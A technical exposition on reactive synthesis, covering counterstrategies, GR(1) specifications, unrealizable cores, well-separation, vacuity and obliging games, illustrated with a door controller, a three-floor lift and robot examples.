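The winning region is empty, and the environment's counterstrategy is to sound both alarms at once. Under assumption $A_1$, the alarms never sound together, so the second round removes no states and the region stays at six. The environment can't force play out of this region, and any policy that always picks a permitted output wins.

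That policy can still lock people in one step after a fire alarm has opened the door. Suppose the fire officer adds a third rule to prevent this, that a door that has just been unlocked stays unlocked for one more step:

$$R_3 = \mathsf{G}\big((\neg o \wedge \mathsf{X}\,o) \to \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{X}\,o\big).$$

The state now has to record whether the door is locked, newly unlocked or unlocked for longer. Under $A_1$ there are three alarm conditions (fire, intruder or neither), so there are nine states. The computation takes four rounds:

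| Round | States removed | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder alarm, door newly unlocked | $R_2$ requires the door to lock and $R_3$ requires it to stay unlocked | 8 |
| 2 | Fire alarm, door locked | The door has to unlock, and the intruder alarm can sound as it does | 7 |
| 3 | Intruder alarm, door locked or unlocked for longer | The door has to be locked next, and the fire alarm can sound then | 5 |
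| 4 | All the others | The intruder alarm can sound next | 0 |

The table, read from the bottom up, gives a counterstrategy in which the intruder alarm sounds on the first step, the fire alarm on the second, and the intruder alarm again on the third. The door has to lock, then unlock, and then be both locked and unlocked. The two alarms never sound together, so the environment satisfies $A_1$. The rule is sensible and removes a real danger, but it makes the specification unrealizable again.

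### One bad run, or a plan that beats every policy

A model checker's counterexample is one bad run. It proves that a particular controller fails, but another controller may succeed. For example, a controller that never locks the door breaks $R_2$ as soon as the intruder alarm sounds, but under $A_1$ the sensible controller satisfies both original rules. A counterstrategy would prove that every controller fails, which finding a bad run for each of a thousand controllers would not.

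The double alarm is a simple counterstrategy because the environment can ignore the door. Other counterstrategies have to react to what the system does. Consider the rule from the previous section that the door must be unlocked exactly when the fire alarm will sound at the next step, $\mathsf{G}(o \leftrightarrow \mathsf{X}\,f)$. No fixed sequence of alarms defeats every policy, because some policy could match it. The environment wins by checking the door at each step and sounding the alarm at the next step exactly when the door is locked.

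Kress-Gazit and Torfah call a fixed sequence that defeats every policy a countertrace, and note that countertraces are hard to compute and don't always exist. They add that for some unrealizable specifications, it takes infinitely many input sequences to defeat all policies. An example with the door is $\mathsf{F}(o \leftrightarrow \mathsf{X}\,f)$, which requires the door to match the next alarm value at least once. Given any finite list of alarm sequences, a policy can wait until the alarms so far fit just one of them, then set the door to match the next value in that sequence. The plan that sets the alarm in response to the door still defeats every policy.

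When a fixed sequence does exist, it makes a good explanation. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) gives a method for searching for such sequences when no shield can exist for a specification. A shield is a program that monitors a policy, possibly a learned one, and replaces its unsafe actions. The method checks whether some sequence of $k$ environment moves has no acceptable response of $k$ system moves. For the door's first two rules, one move is enough (both alarms). With all three rules and $A_1$, the sequence has three alarms. The explanation doesn't refer to the shielded policy, so it holds however sophisticated that policy is.

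Finding a policy or a counterstrategy can be difficult, but a model checker can check either one once it exists. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) uses this to check answers from large reasoning models, which it reports outperform dedicated synthesis tools, and splits the check into smaller ones. A proposed policy must meet each requirement whenever the assumptions hold, which takes one check per requirement. A proposed counterstrategy must satisfy each assumption while breaking the requirements taken together, which takes one check per assumption. If the reasoning model finds neither, the specification may be realizable or unrealizable.

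### What the check costs

Synthesis from full LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Pnueli explains that translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton can cause an exponential increase in size, and making that automaton deterministic can cause a second. Better algorithms can't avoid this in the worst case, because the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, a result that *Reactive Synthesis* (Piterman, 2022) credits to Pnueli and Rosner. Restricting the logic to finite traces doesn't lower the complexity, according to *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026).

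Pnueli recalls that the result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time. Interest revived partly because many practical specifications fit a simpler form, GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, describe the form and an algorithm for it. Assumptions and requirements can each be of three kinds:

- **Initial conditions** restrict the first step.
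- **Safety conditions** restrict each step and the one after it. $A_1$, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are of this kind.
- **Justice conditions** say that something happens infinitely often. The insurer's rule that the door is locked again and again, $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\neg o$, is one.

Write $\theta$ for the initial conditions, $\rho$ for the safety conditions and $J_i$ for the justice conditions, with $e$ for the environment and $s$ for the system. Maoz and Ringert (2019), in *Spectra*, a description of a specification language built on GR(1), give the formula that the system has to realize:

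$$(\theta_e \to \theta_s) \;\wedge\; \big(\theta_e \to \mathsf{G}((\mathsf{H}\,\rho_e) \to \rho_s)\big) \;\wedge\; \Big((\theta_e \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\rho_e) \to \big(\textstyle\bigwedge_i \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,J^e_i \to \bigwedge_j \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,J^s_j\big)\Big).$$

$\mathsf{H}$ means "at every step so far". The middle part requires the system to obey its safety rules as long as the environment has obeyed its own, so the system can't break a rule first and rely on the environment to break an assumption later. The last part requires the system to achieve its recurring goals only if the environment achieves all of its own.

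Some common requirements need a small translation to fit the form. For example, "every request eventually gets a grant", $\mathsf{G}(r \to \mathsf{F}\,g)$, is neither a safety condition nor a justice condition. To express it, one can add a helper variable that turns on with an unanswered request and off with a grant, then require that variable to be off infinitely often.

The algorithm of Bloem and colleagues needs on the order of $mnN^2$ steps for $m$ justice assumptions, $n$ justice requirements and $N$ states, where each step processes a whole set of states. The bound is polynomial in $N$, but $N$ doubles with every true-or-false variable, so a specification with many variables can still be too large for the algorithm to handle in practice.

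The check can be much faster than the bound suggests. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) gives a specification for a small robot that carries cargo between stations. One version had 23 Boolean variables, or about 8.4 million states, with six justice assumptions and three justice requirements. The bound for this version is about $10^{15}$ steps, but the realizability check took 0.2 seconds on a laptop. A second version with 26 variables took 0.7 seconds.

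A realizable specification can still lack an important rule. One controller for the forklift met every requirement in its specification but broke the lifting mechanism by trying to lift cargo when it had already lifted some. Maoz and Ringert then added a rule against this.

### Narrowing the fault down to a core

A specification may have dozens of requirements, and a verdict of "unrealizable" doesn't show which ones conflict. *Diagnostic Information for Realizability* (Cimatti, Roveri and colleagues, 2008) formally defines a minimal explanation, which later papers call an unrealizable core. This is a set of requirements that no policy can meet together, but that becomes realizable if any one of them is removed.

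The search for a core relies on the fact that unrealizability is monotonic in the requirements: adding requirements to an unrealizable set leaves it unrealizable. A policy that met the larger set would also meet every requirement in the smaller one, which no policy can do. (Assumptions work the other way. Adding one restricts the environment, and may make the specification realizable, as $A_1$ did.)

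The simplest algorithm tries to remove the requirements one at a time. If the rest are still unrealizable, it discards the requirement for good, and otherwise it puts the requirement back. Take the door with $A_1$, the three rules and a fourth, that a lamp above the door is lit whenever the door is unlocked:

1. Without the lamp rule, the others are still unrealizable. Discard it.
2. Without $R_3$, the sensible controller succeeds. Keep $R_3$.
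3. Without $R_2$, a door that is always unlocked succeeds. Keep $R_2$.
4. Without $R_1$, a door that is always locked succeeds. Keep $R_1$.

The core is $\{R_1, R_2, R_3\}$. Any two of these rules are compatible under $A_1$, so comparing the rules in pairs would not reveal the conflict.

Monotonicity also explains why one pass is enough. When the algorithm keeps a requirement, the set without it is realizable. Later removals only make that set smaller, so it remains realizable, and the algorithm never has to reconsider the requirement.

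Removing requirements one at a time takes one realizability check per requirement. The delta debugging algorithm (DDMin) tries to remove larger groups. It splits the requirements into two halves and checks each. If one half is unrealizable alone, the algorithm discards the other and continues. With eight requirements and a conflict between the first two, it needs four checks instead of eight. Two checks narrow the set to the conflicting pair, and two more confirm that neither requirement is unrealizable alone.

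If the conflicting requirements are in different halves, both halves are realizable. DDMin then splits the set into smaller parts and tries removing one part at a time. In the worst case, the number of checks grows with the square of the number of requirements, which is more than removing them one by one would take. Still, earlier researchers found DDMin almost always much faster on real specifications, especially on the longest ones.

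### A lift with six cores

Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, use a lift that serves three floors as their example. The environment controls a request button on each floor. The specification assumes that no button is on at first, that a request stays on until the lift reaches that floor, and that it goes off at the next step. The controller has nine requirements:

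- **Start:** The lift starts on floor 1.
- **One floor at a time:** The lift stays where it is or moves to an adjacent floor.
- **No idle climbing:** The lift doesn't move up unless a request is on.
- **Answer 1, Answer 2, Answer 3:** The lift eventually answers each request from that floor.
- **Visit 1, Visit 2, Visit 3:** The lift visits that floor infinitely often.

Each requirement is reasonable by itself, but the specification is unrealizable. It has six different cores:

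| Core | How the environment wins |
|---|---|
| Start, No idle climbing, Visit 2 | Nobody presses a button, so the lift never leaves floor 1 |
| Start, No idle climbing, Visit 3 | The same |
| No idle climbing, Visit 1, Visit 2 | Nobody presses a button, so the lift can't go back up from floor 1 |
| No idle climbing, Visit 1, Visit 3 | The same |
| No idle climbing, Visit 2, Visit 3 | Nobody presses a button, so the lift can't go back up from floor 2 |
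| One floor at a time, No idle climbing, Answer 1, Visit 3 | Someone calls the lift to floor 1, and nobody presses a button again |

The last core is the least obvious, because the lift can climb one floor. It may move up while the request on floor 1 is still on, but it can get only as far as floor 2. By the next step the request is off, so the lift can't go any higher. If it could move two floors at once, it would reach floor 3 in time, so this core, unlike the others, includes the rule about adjacent floors.

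"No idle climbing" is the only requirement in all six cores, so it is the only one whose removal alone makes the specification realizable. Without it, no core remains, and the lift can travel up and down forever. Removing any other requirement leaves at least one core intact. For example, an engineer who saw only the first core might drop "Start" and find the specification still unrealizable, because four cores don't contain it.

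A requirement that all cores share is a good place to look first, but it isn't necessarily the faulty one. "No idle climbing" is a sensible rule, perhaps meant to save electricity, and the engineer may prefer to keep it. The smallest alternative is then to remove both "Visit 2" and "Visit 3", which together form a correction set, a concept discussed in a later section. An earlier specification of a similar lift by Bloem and colleagues is realizable. It keeps the rule against climbing without a request, but instead of visiting every floor, the lift has to return to floor 1 again and again unless requests keep coming.

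The fault may also be a missing assumption, which a core cannot identify because it contains only requirements. Suppose the engineer assumes that some button is on infinitely often. The lift can then climb to floor 3, waiting at each floor until a request allows it to continue, before coming back down and starting again. This policy meets all nine requirements. Whether the assumption is acceptable depends on the building. The cores are the same whether the engineer forgot the assumption or left it out on purpose.

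Some specifications have no requirement common to all cores. For example, two separate conflicts in the same document would give two cores with no requirements in common, so changing any one requirement could not resolve both.

### Faster searches

Maoz and Shalom developed two algorithms for GR(1) specifications. The first, QuickCore, finds one core. A realizability check typically runs much faster when there are fewer justice requirements, so QuickCore deals with those first:

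1. It checks whether the specification is unrealizable without any justice requirements. If so, it discards them all. It can then discard the justice assumptions too, because the environment must be able to win in a finite number of steps, and an assumption about what happens infinitely often doesn't restrict it there.
2. If not, it uses DDMin to reduce the justice requirements while keeping everything else.
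3. It reduces the safety requirements in the same way.
4. It removes initial requirements one by one. These don't affect the winning region, so the algorithm computes the region once and then only checks whether the system can start inside it.

The second algorithm, Punch, finds all the cores. It starts with one core and removes each of its members in turn from the full specification. If the remaining requirements are realizable, that member is in every core. Otherwise, at least one other core doesn't contain it, and Punch searches the remaining requirements for such cores in the same way. This can't miss a core, because every other core lacks at least one member of the first.

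For the lift, the first core Punch finds is "Start", "No idle climbing" and "Visit 2". Removing "No idle climbing" makes the specification realizable, but removing either of the other two doesn't, so "No idle climbing" is the only requirement common to all six cores. Punch establishes this in three checks, before finding any of the other five cores.

Maoz and Shalom tested the algorithms on 40 unrealizable specifications for Lego robots, 14 from a class in 2015 and 26 from a class in 2017. They added 30 specifications of two hardware designs, which earlier researchers had made unrealizable and enlarged artificially. The table shows QuickCore's running time as a fraction of DDMin's, grouped by how long DDMin took:

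| Specifications | Up to 0.1 s | 0.1–1 s | 1–10 s | 10–100 s | Over 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 2015 | 0.79 | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Robots, 2017 | 1.38 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| Hardware | 1.53 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

QuickCore was slower than DDMin only where both finished almost immediately. On the 2017 specifications that took DDMin longest, QuickCore was more than 60 times as fast. The median reduction in realizability checks was only 11% to 20%, so most of the speed-up probably comes from faster checks.

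The cores in the robot specifications were usually small, with about 5 requirements out of 25. But 28 of the 40 specifications had more than one core, 14 had at least five, and four had at least 100. A tool that reports only one core therefore often misses other conflicts.

Punch found every core within 100 seconds for all 14 specifications from 2015, and within the ten-minute limit for 22 of the 26 from 2017. A naive search finished fewer than half of the robot specifications. Punch finished at most 6 of the 30 hardware designs, and the naive search finished none. The number of cores can grow exponentially with the number of requirements, so no algorithm can list them all quickly in every case. Finding the requirements common to all cores takes less computation, because it needs only one core and then one check for each of that core's members.

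The robot specifications came from third-year students with no experience of temporal logic, and professional engineers may make different mistakes. Maoz and Shalom also didn't test whether seeing a core helps engineers understand the conflict or repair it faster.

They did find that a tool can return a misleading core if it treats the definitions of helper variables as fixed background. In their example, an output $b$ must start as true and must always equal a helper variable $a$, which is defined to start as false. Such a tool reports only the two rules about $b$. Those rules are realizable if $a$ can start as true, so the correct core also includes the starting value of $a$. The same problem can arise whenever a tool translates a specification into a simpler form and then reports which parts conflict.

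### Robots and people in the kitchen

Some conflicts are hard to see in the text of a specification because the rules conflict only when the environment behaves in certain ways. In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) give a robot two commands, "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen". The first means that the robot must always eventually be in any room the person visits. Neither command mentions both the person and the kitchen, and the robot can obey both while the person stays elsewhere. The counterstrategy is for the person to walk into the kitchen and stay there. The robot can therefore guarantee both commands only if the person won't do this, which the robot doesn't control.

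Raman and Kress-Gazit explain such conflicts with an interactive game. The user controls the robot on a map, and the program plays the counterstrategy. When the user tries to make the robot follow the person into the kitchen, the program blocks the move and displays the command that forbids it. A counterstrategy for a larger specification can be too complicated to read, so users may understand the conflict more easily by playing against it.

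They distinguish two ways for a robot to fail. In a deadlock, the robot reaches a state with no permitted move. For example, one robot must stay where it is when it senses a person, but must also not be in a certain room at that time. If someone appears while it is in that room, staying and leaving both break a rule. In a livelock, the robot can keep moving forever without breaking a safety rule but can never reach a goal. The kitchen example and the lift that nobody calls are livelocks, and the door's double alarm is a deadlock.

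The distinction affects how easily a program can find the cause. For a deadlock, the program can write the current state, the next inputs and the safety rules as one Boolean formula. A SAT solver, which looks for values that make such a formula true, then finds a minimal contradictory part. For the double alarm, that part would be the two alarms with $R_1$ and $R_2$. This method avoids many of the slower realizability checks.

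For a livelock, this method requires choosing how many steps to look ahead, and a poor choice can give a misleading result. In one example, a robot starts in the kitchen and has to patrol a distant room, but must avoid the hallway that leads there. If the program looks only a few steps ahead, the robot couldn't reach the room within those steps even through the hallway, so the program reports only the building's layout as the cause and omits the rule against using the hallway. Raman and Kress-Gazit generally used 15 steps in their examples, and finding the smallest sufficient number efficiently remained an open problem.

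They also treat the assumptions about the environment as fixed, so the cores they find depend on those assumptions. In the door example, if the alarms never sound together, the only core is $\{R_1, R_2, R_3\}$. If they can, the only core is $\{R_1, R_2\}$, because no policy can satisfy both rules when both alarms sound. If the alarms never sound together and the intruder alarm also never sounds directly after the fire alarm, there is no core, since a policy can satisfy all three rules.

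## Can a system comply by preventing its requirements from applying?

In the example so far, the door's controller could only lock and unlock the door, so it could not affect the alarms. But many systems can affect the triggers of their own requirements. If two requirements conflict only when their triggers occur together, such a system can satisfy both by preventing that from happening.

### A door that can mute its alarm

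Suppose the controller can also mute the intruder sensor, perhaps so that cleaners can work at night. Let $m$ mean that the controller mutes the sensor at this step. There are two assumptions about the environment:

$$A_4 = \neg l \qquad\qquad A_5 = \mathsf{G}(m \to \mathsf{X}\,\neg l)$$

The intruder alarm is silent at step 0 and one step after any muting. The specification no longer includes $A_1$, so both alarms may sound together.

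A controller that mutes the sensor at every step and leaves the door unlocked satisfies both $R_1$ and $R_2$. $R_1$ holds because the door is unlocked whenever the fire alarm sounds, and $R_2$ holds vacuously because the intruder alarm never sounds. The specification has become realizable, but the door never locks, even though the security manager wanted it to lock against intruders.

Every policy that meets this specification has to mute the sensor at every step. If a policy ever leaves the sensor on, both alarms can sound at the next step, and then $R_1$ and $R_2$ require opposite things. So a synthesis tool that returns a muting controller has returned the only kind of solution the specification allows.

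Scores give the same incentive to mute alarms. In the earlier model with occasional double alarms, muting raises the best score over a year from about 0.59 to 1, so a program that searches for the best policy will return one that mutes them. If the alarms could never coincide, the sensible controller would also score 1, so muting would have no advantage.

A policy may not need to mute the sensor all the time. If a smoke warning always comes one step before the fire alarm, the controller can mute the sensor only after a smoke warning and respond to intruders normally the rest of the time. $R_2$ then has an interesting witness, so a vacuity check on $R_2$ doesn't detect a problem. But a burglar who uses a smoke canister can unlock the door and keep the intruder alarm silent. Only a check on the joint requirement for $f \wedge l$ would detect this.

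### Forcing the environment to break an assumption

The muting controller leaves every assumption true. A system can also avoid a requirement by making an assumption false, since the requirements apply only while the assumptions hold.

Suppose the specification also assumes that someone tests the intruder alarm again and again, $A_6 = \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,l$. The three assumptions are consistent, because they can all hold if the controller leaves the sensor on. But if the controller mutes the sensor forever, no trace satisfies all three. The formula $(A_4 \wedge A_5 \wedge A_6) \to (R_1 \wedge R_2)$ is then true whatever the door does, even if it stays locked during a fire. This is the principle of explosion again, but the contradiction comes from the assumptions together with the policy, so a consistency check on the assumptions alone would not find it.

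Under GR(1), the restricted logic from the previous section, breaking a justice assumption such as $A_6$ doesn't release the system from its safety rules, so the door must still open in a fire. But the system no longer has to meet its recurring goals. If the specification includes the insurer's rule that the door is locked again and again, the muting controller can ignore it.

*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) illustrates a related loophole that GR(1) closes. Suppose the environment must turn on a signal $q$ at least every other step, but may do so only while the system's output $r$ is on. If the system keeps $r$ off for two steps in a row, the environment must break one of these assumptions. Under an ordinary implication, the system could do this even if a requirement forbade it, but under GR(1) the system may not break a requirement before the environment breaks an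 assumption.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives the example of a robot that shares a six-cell maze with a moving obstacle and has to visit two opposite corners infinitely often. The obstacle could block the middle passage forever, so the specification assumes that the obstacle is a second robot, which visits the other two corners infinitely often. The sensible strategy is to wait until the obstacle has passed.

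The synthesis tool slugs produced a different strategy. Once the obstacle has moved through the passage, the robot goes to one of the obstacle's corners and stays there forever. If the obstacle doesn't set off at once, the robot parks in the passage instead. Either way, the obstacle can no longer visit both its corners, so the assumption fails and the robot doesn't have to visit its own corners.

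### A test for well-separation

Klein and Pnueli called an environment *well-separated* if the system can't force it to violate its assumptions. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, describe how a GR(1) tool can test for this. It keeps the assumptions but discards all the requirements, and puts a single impossible goal in their place:

$$\theta_s = \mathit{true}, \qquad \rho_s = \mathit{true}, \qquad J^s = \mathit{false}.$$

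No trace satisfies "false" infinitely often, so the system can win this game only by making an assumption fail. If it can win from any state that the environment can reach, the specification is not well-separated. The tool can then reduce the assumptions to a minimal set that causes the problem. For the door with the alarm test, that set is $A_5$ and $A_6$.

Without $A_6$, the muting door passes this test. The environment can satisfy $A_4$ and $A_5$ by never sounding the intruder alarm, so the system can't force a violation. Well-separation therefore doesn't rule out a system that merely avoids a trigger.

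The test can also give unnecessary warnings, because it ignores the requirements. If a rule forbade muting altogether ($\mathsf{G}\,\neg m$), the test would still report the door with $A_6$, although no GR(1) controller that obeyed the rule could exploit the fault.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, analysed 79 specifications and concluded that poor separation is a common problem. Majumdar and colleagues write that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that violate assumptions. In their experiments, the synthesis tool slugs returned a blocking strategy for all five mazes in which blocking was possible. They had designed these mazes to show the problem, so the result is little evidence of how often it occurs elsewhere.

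Engineers can easily miss the fault because synthesis succeeds and returns a controller. In their forklift study, Maoz and Ringert could trace an early controller's moves to parts of the specification, including moves meant to stop the environment from meeting an assumption. Later controllers were too large to inspect by hand.

### Leaving the environment a way to comply

Majumdar and colleagues change the synthesis problem so that blocking no longer counts as a solution. They require a policy to be *non-conflicting*, which means that after any finite course of events under the policy, the environment can still go on to meet its justice assumptions. Write $L(\pi)$ for the set of traces that policy $\pi$ allows, $L_A$ for the traces that meet the justice assumptions, and $\mathrm{pfx}$ for the set of all finite beginnings of a set of traces. The condition is

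$$\mathrm{pfx}(L(\pi)) = \mathrm{pfx}(L(\pi) \cap L_A).$$

An engineer can't add this condition to the specification as another LTL requirement, because LTL describes one trace at a time and the condition depends on what else could have happened. Majumdar and colleagues modify the GR(1) algorithm by adding a fourth nested loop to the usual three. The worst-case number of operations on sets of states grows at the same rate as in the standard algorithm.

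In practice, the new algorithm was slower and its controllers were larger. The table compares the two algorithms on the original mazes and on a modified version, in which the obstacle can jump over the robot and blocking is impossible:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Blocking possible: usual algorithm | Blocking possible: non-conflicting | Blocking impossible: usual algorithm | Blocking impossible: non-conflicting |
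|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s | 35 states, under 1 s | 50 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s | 1,119 states, 1 s | 1,513 states, 13 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s | 3,926 states, 37 s | 6,000 states, 163 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s | 744 states, under 1 s | 2,318 states, 4 s |
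| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s | 4,938 states, 2 s | 15,465 states, 54 s |

Much of the extra size comes from making the robot visit its corners instead of blocking the obstacle. In the 3 × 20 maze, the usual algorithm produces a controller with 64 states when it can block the obstacle, but 3,926 when it can't and the robot has to keep visiting its corners. For the wide mazes, the non-conflicting controllers are still about three times as large as the usual ones that do the same job.

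A non-conflicting policy leaves the environment some way to comply, but the real environment may not be able to use it. Majumdar and colleagues imagine an obstacle that must return to its first corner to recharge before it can go on to the second. If the robot leaves only the direct route to the second corner open, the real obstacle is stuck, even though the modelled one could comply.

For the door with $A_6$, no non-conflicting policy exists. The controller would have to leave the sensor on at some point to allow the alarm test, and both alarms could then sound together. The tool would therefore report the specification as unrealizable, revealing the original conflict. Without $A_6$, permanent muting counts as non-conflicting for the same reason it passes the well-separation test.

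*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) takes a similar approach. Its "kind" controllers never prevent the environment from meeting an assumption, even where the specification would allow it. The paper also provides faster ways to detect poor separation.

Conner and colleagues keep the usual synthesis algorithm and check the controller afterwards. Their software synthesizes robot supervisors, which are controllers that choose the robot's next action when the last one succeeds or fails. It searches each supervisor for states from which the robot can no longer reach its goal, and stops if it finds any. They tried several ways of writing the specifications for tasks such as making coffee and flying a small drone. One version, which relied on a fairness assumption about retried actions, could produce supervisors that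 met the specification but entered a cycle with no route to the goal. Rejecting a supervisor this way doesn't show whether a better one exists.

### Demanding a witness for every requirement

None of these methods detects a system that avoids a trigger without breaking an assumption. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2021), in *Vacuity in Synthesis*, address vacuity directly. Model checkers look for vacuous passes after somebody has built a system, whereas this method makes a non-vacuous pass part of the synthesis problem. The controller must satisfy

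$$\mathsf{A}\,\varphi \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{\psi} \mathsf{E}\,\neg\varphi[\psi \leftarrow \bot].$$

The first part means that every trace satisfies the specification $\varphi$. The second part means that for each basic statement $\psi$ in $\varphi$ (or its negation), at least one trace, called an interesting witness, would violate $\varphi$ if $\psi$ were replaced with $\bot$, the hardest replacement to satisfy.

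Their tool sets a maximum number of states for the controller and uses an SMT solver to choose its transitions and outputs. It adds constraints that rule out any trace that violates $\varphi$. For each witness, the solver also marks a path through the controller and numbers the states along it, under rules that allow a valid numbering only if the path is a genuine witness. If the solver finds no solution, the tool can allow more states and try again.

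For the muting door, $\varphi$ is $(A_4 \wedge A_5) \to (R_1 \wedge R_2)$. The witness for the response in $R_2$ is a trace on which both assumptions hold and the intruder alarm sounds. Permanent muting allows no such trace, and every other policy fails when both alarms sound, so no controller meets the new demand. The search alone wouldn't prove this, because it can only rule out controllers one size at a time.

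If $A_1$ is added, so that the alarms never coincide, the sensible controller succeeds with the sensor on and supplies the witness. A controller that permanently mutes the sensor after the first step also succeeds and supplies a witness, because the alarm could sound at step 1, so requiring only one witness is a weak demand.

Bloem, Chockler and colleagues therefore also compare controllers, calling one less vacuous than another if it produces witnesses for every input sequence that the other does and for at least one more. Their tool can search repeatedly for a less vacuous controller, and this search would favour controllers that leave the sensor on for longer.

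Some specifications have no least vacuous controller. One example is the rule that if a request stays on forever, a grant must eventually follow. A controller can wait ten steps to see whether the request goes away before it issues a grant. Waiting eleven steps is less vacuous, and waiting twelve is less vacuous still, but a controller that waits forever breaks the rule. Other specifications have several least vacuous controllers that exercise different parts of the specification, so somebody has to choose between them.

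Bloem, Chockler and colleagues tested the tool on three small arbiters, which grant two clients access to a shared resource. They deleted parts of each specification, such as the rule against unnecessary grants, and checked whether the tool still found a controller that met the full version. It did in all three cases, after three, four and one rounds of improvement. They stress that this won't always work, and the search took longer on average than ordinary synthesis.

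These results are only indirect evidence about systems that prevent their requirements from applying, such as a door that mutes its alarm, because the arbiters can't stop their clients from making requests. The tool corrected a different fault, in which a controller issued grants whether or not a client had requested them.

### Obliging games

A stronger demand is that a trigger should remain possible however long the system has been running. Chatterjee, Horn and Löding introduced a suitable framework, obliging games, in 2010. The system has a strong objective, which it must achieve against every environment, and a weak objective, which it only has to leave possible. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (2024) calls a strategy graciously winning if every trace it allows meets the strong objective and every finite beginning of such a trace can continue so that it also meets the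 weak one.

For the door, the strong objective is $R_1 \wedge R_2$, and the weak objective could be that the intruder alarm sounds infinitely often. If the assumptions, including $A_1$, are rules of the game that the environment can't break, the controller that mutes the sensor after one step loses, because the alarm can never sound again. The sensible controller wins if it leaves the sensor on.

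A program can solve an obliging game by translating it into an ordinary one. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) gives the size of the resulting game and the memory its strategy needs when the strong objective is a parity condition, a standard type in which the winner depends on which of several "colours" keep recurring. Suppose the obliging game has $n$ states and $2k$ colours, and an automaton with $q$ states recognises the weak objective. The ordinary game then has on the order of $nq$ states and $2k+2$ colours, and the strategy needs a memory of size $2qk$. Two states are enough to recognise "the alarm sounds infinitely often", so the door's game would grow only by a constant factor.

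Majumdar and colleagues point out that obliging games are harder to win than the version they propose, because the strong objective doesn't depend on the environment meeting its assumptions. The engineer also has to choose the weak objective well. The controller that mutes the sensor only after a smoke warning still lets the intruder alarm sound at other times, so it meets the weak objective above. To exclude this controller, the weak objective would have to require both alarms to sound together, and then no strategy would win. These methods can stop a controller from avoiding a conflict, but they can't make the two rules compatible.

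### The policy that does nothing

In the extreme case, a system avoids triggering any of its requirements by doing nothing. Suppose a forklift has to drive slowly while carrying cargo, sound its horn when it reverses, and give way when it crosses an aisle. A forklift that never leaves its station meets all three rules, and a verifier would correctly report full compliance.

A system can't always comply by doing nothing. In the original door example, the alarms sound whatever the controller does, and a door that never moves breaks one of the two rules. Standing still can also harm others, as it does in the maze when the robot parks permanently.

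Engineers usually rule out the idle policy by requiring progress, for example that the forklift delivers cargo infinitely often. But this is a justice requirement, and under GR(1) the system doesn't have to meet such requirements when a justice assumption fails. An early version of Maoz and Ringert's forklift specification assumed that the station sensor's reading doesn't change while the forklift is stationary. If a specification also assumed that the reading changes infinitely often, the forklift could make that assumption false by staying parked, and would then not have to deliver anything. So well-separation still matters after an engineer has added a progress requirement.

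*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* says that meeting the requirements whenever the assumptions hold is "a very incomplete notion" of what is desirable in a system. It adds other goals, including fulfilling the requirements as well as possible even when the assumptions fail. The parked forklift is correct in that first, narrow sense but fails this goal because it could still deliver cargo.

### When avoiding a trigger is right

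Sometimes a system should prevent the conditions that trigger its requirements from occurring together. Suppose a self-driving car must not stop inside a junction and must stop behind stationary traffic. The rules conflict if the car is in the junction and the traffic ahead is stationary. The car can't control the traffic, but it can wait outside the junction until there is room on the far side, as careful human drivers do. If the only road in the world model is permanently jammed, the car never enters the junction and the first rule holds vacuously. This doesn't indicate a fault in the car or the rule.

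Many emergency rules would ideally never take effect. For example, a requirement to shut down a reactor if it overheats never applies if the cooling always works. A vacuity warning about such a rule is worth reading, but it doesn't prove that the policy is bad.

The car avoids the dangerous situation, but the muting door only suppresses the signal that reports one. An engineer can remove this shortcut by writing the rule about the intruder instead of the alarm. If $i$ means that there is an intruder in the building, the rule becomes $\mathsf{G}(i \to \mathsf{X}\,\neg o)$, and muting the sensor no longer keeps it from applying. The specification is then unrealizable again if an intruder can be present during a fire. The new rule also complicates the model, because a real controller learns about $i$ only through the sensor, so the engineer has to state how reliable the sensor is.

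Preventing the event itself can be wrong too. A lift that must answer every call could comply by locking the lobby so that nobody can reach the button. The lift exists to serve calls, whereas the reactor's designers want to prevent overheating. The formula $\mathsf{G}(p \to \mathsf{F}\,q)$ is the same in both cases, so a tool can't distinguish them unless someone states which triggers the system may prevent. For triggers it may not prevent, the engineer can demand a witness or set a weak objective. Maoz and Ringert similarly wanted a tool to find forced violations of assumptions automatically, and an engineer to decide whether the behaviour was desired.

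## What can still be proved if some requirements are dropped or limited?

When both alarms sound, no policy can satisfy both $R_1$ and $R_2$. A verifier can still prove something useful about the door if an engineer first drops a requirement, narrows it, or assumes that the conflict never arises. The engineer can also settle for a policy that no other policy improves on. None of these options needs probabilities, but they lead to quite different guarantees.

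### Dropping requirements

A correction set is a minimal set of requirements whose removal makes the rest realizable. The remaining requirements form a maximal realizable subset. Some policy meets them all, but restoring any one dropped requirement makes the specification unrealizable again.

A set of requirements is realizable exactly when it contains no unrealizable core, so removing requirements restores realizability exactly when at least one is removed from every core. The correction sets are therefore the minimal sets that overlap with every core, known as minimal hitting sets. Conversely, the cores are the minimal hitting sets of the correction sets.

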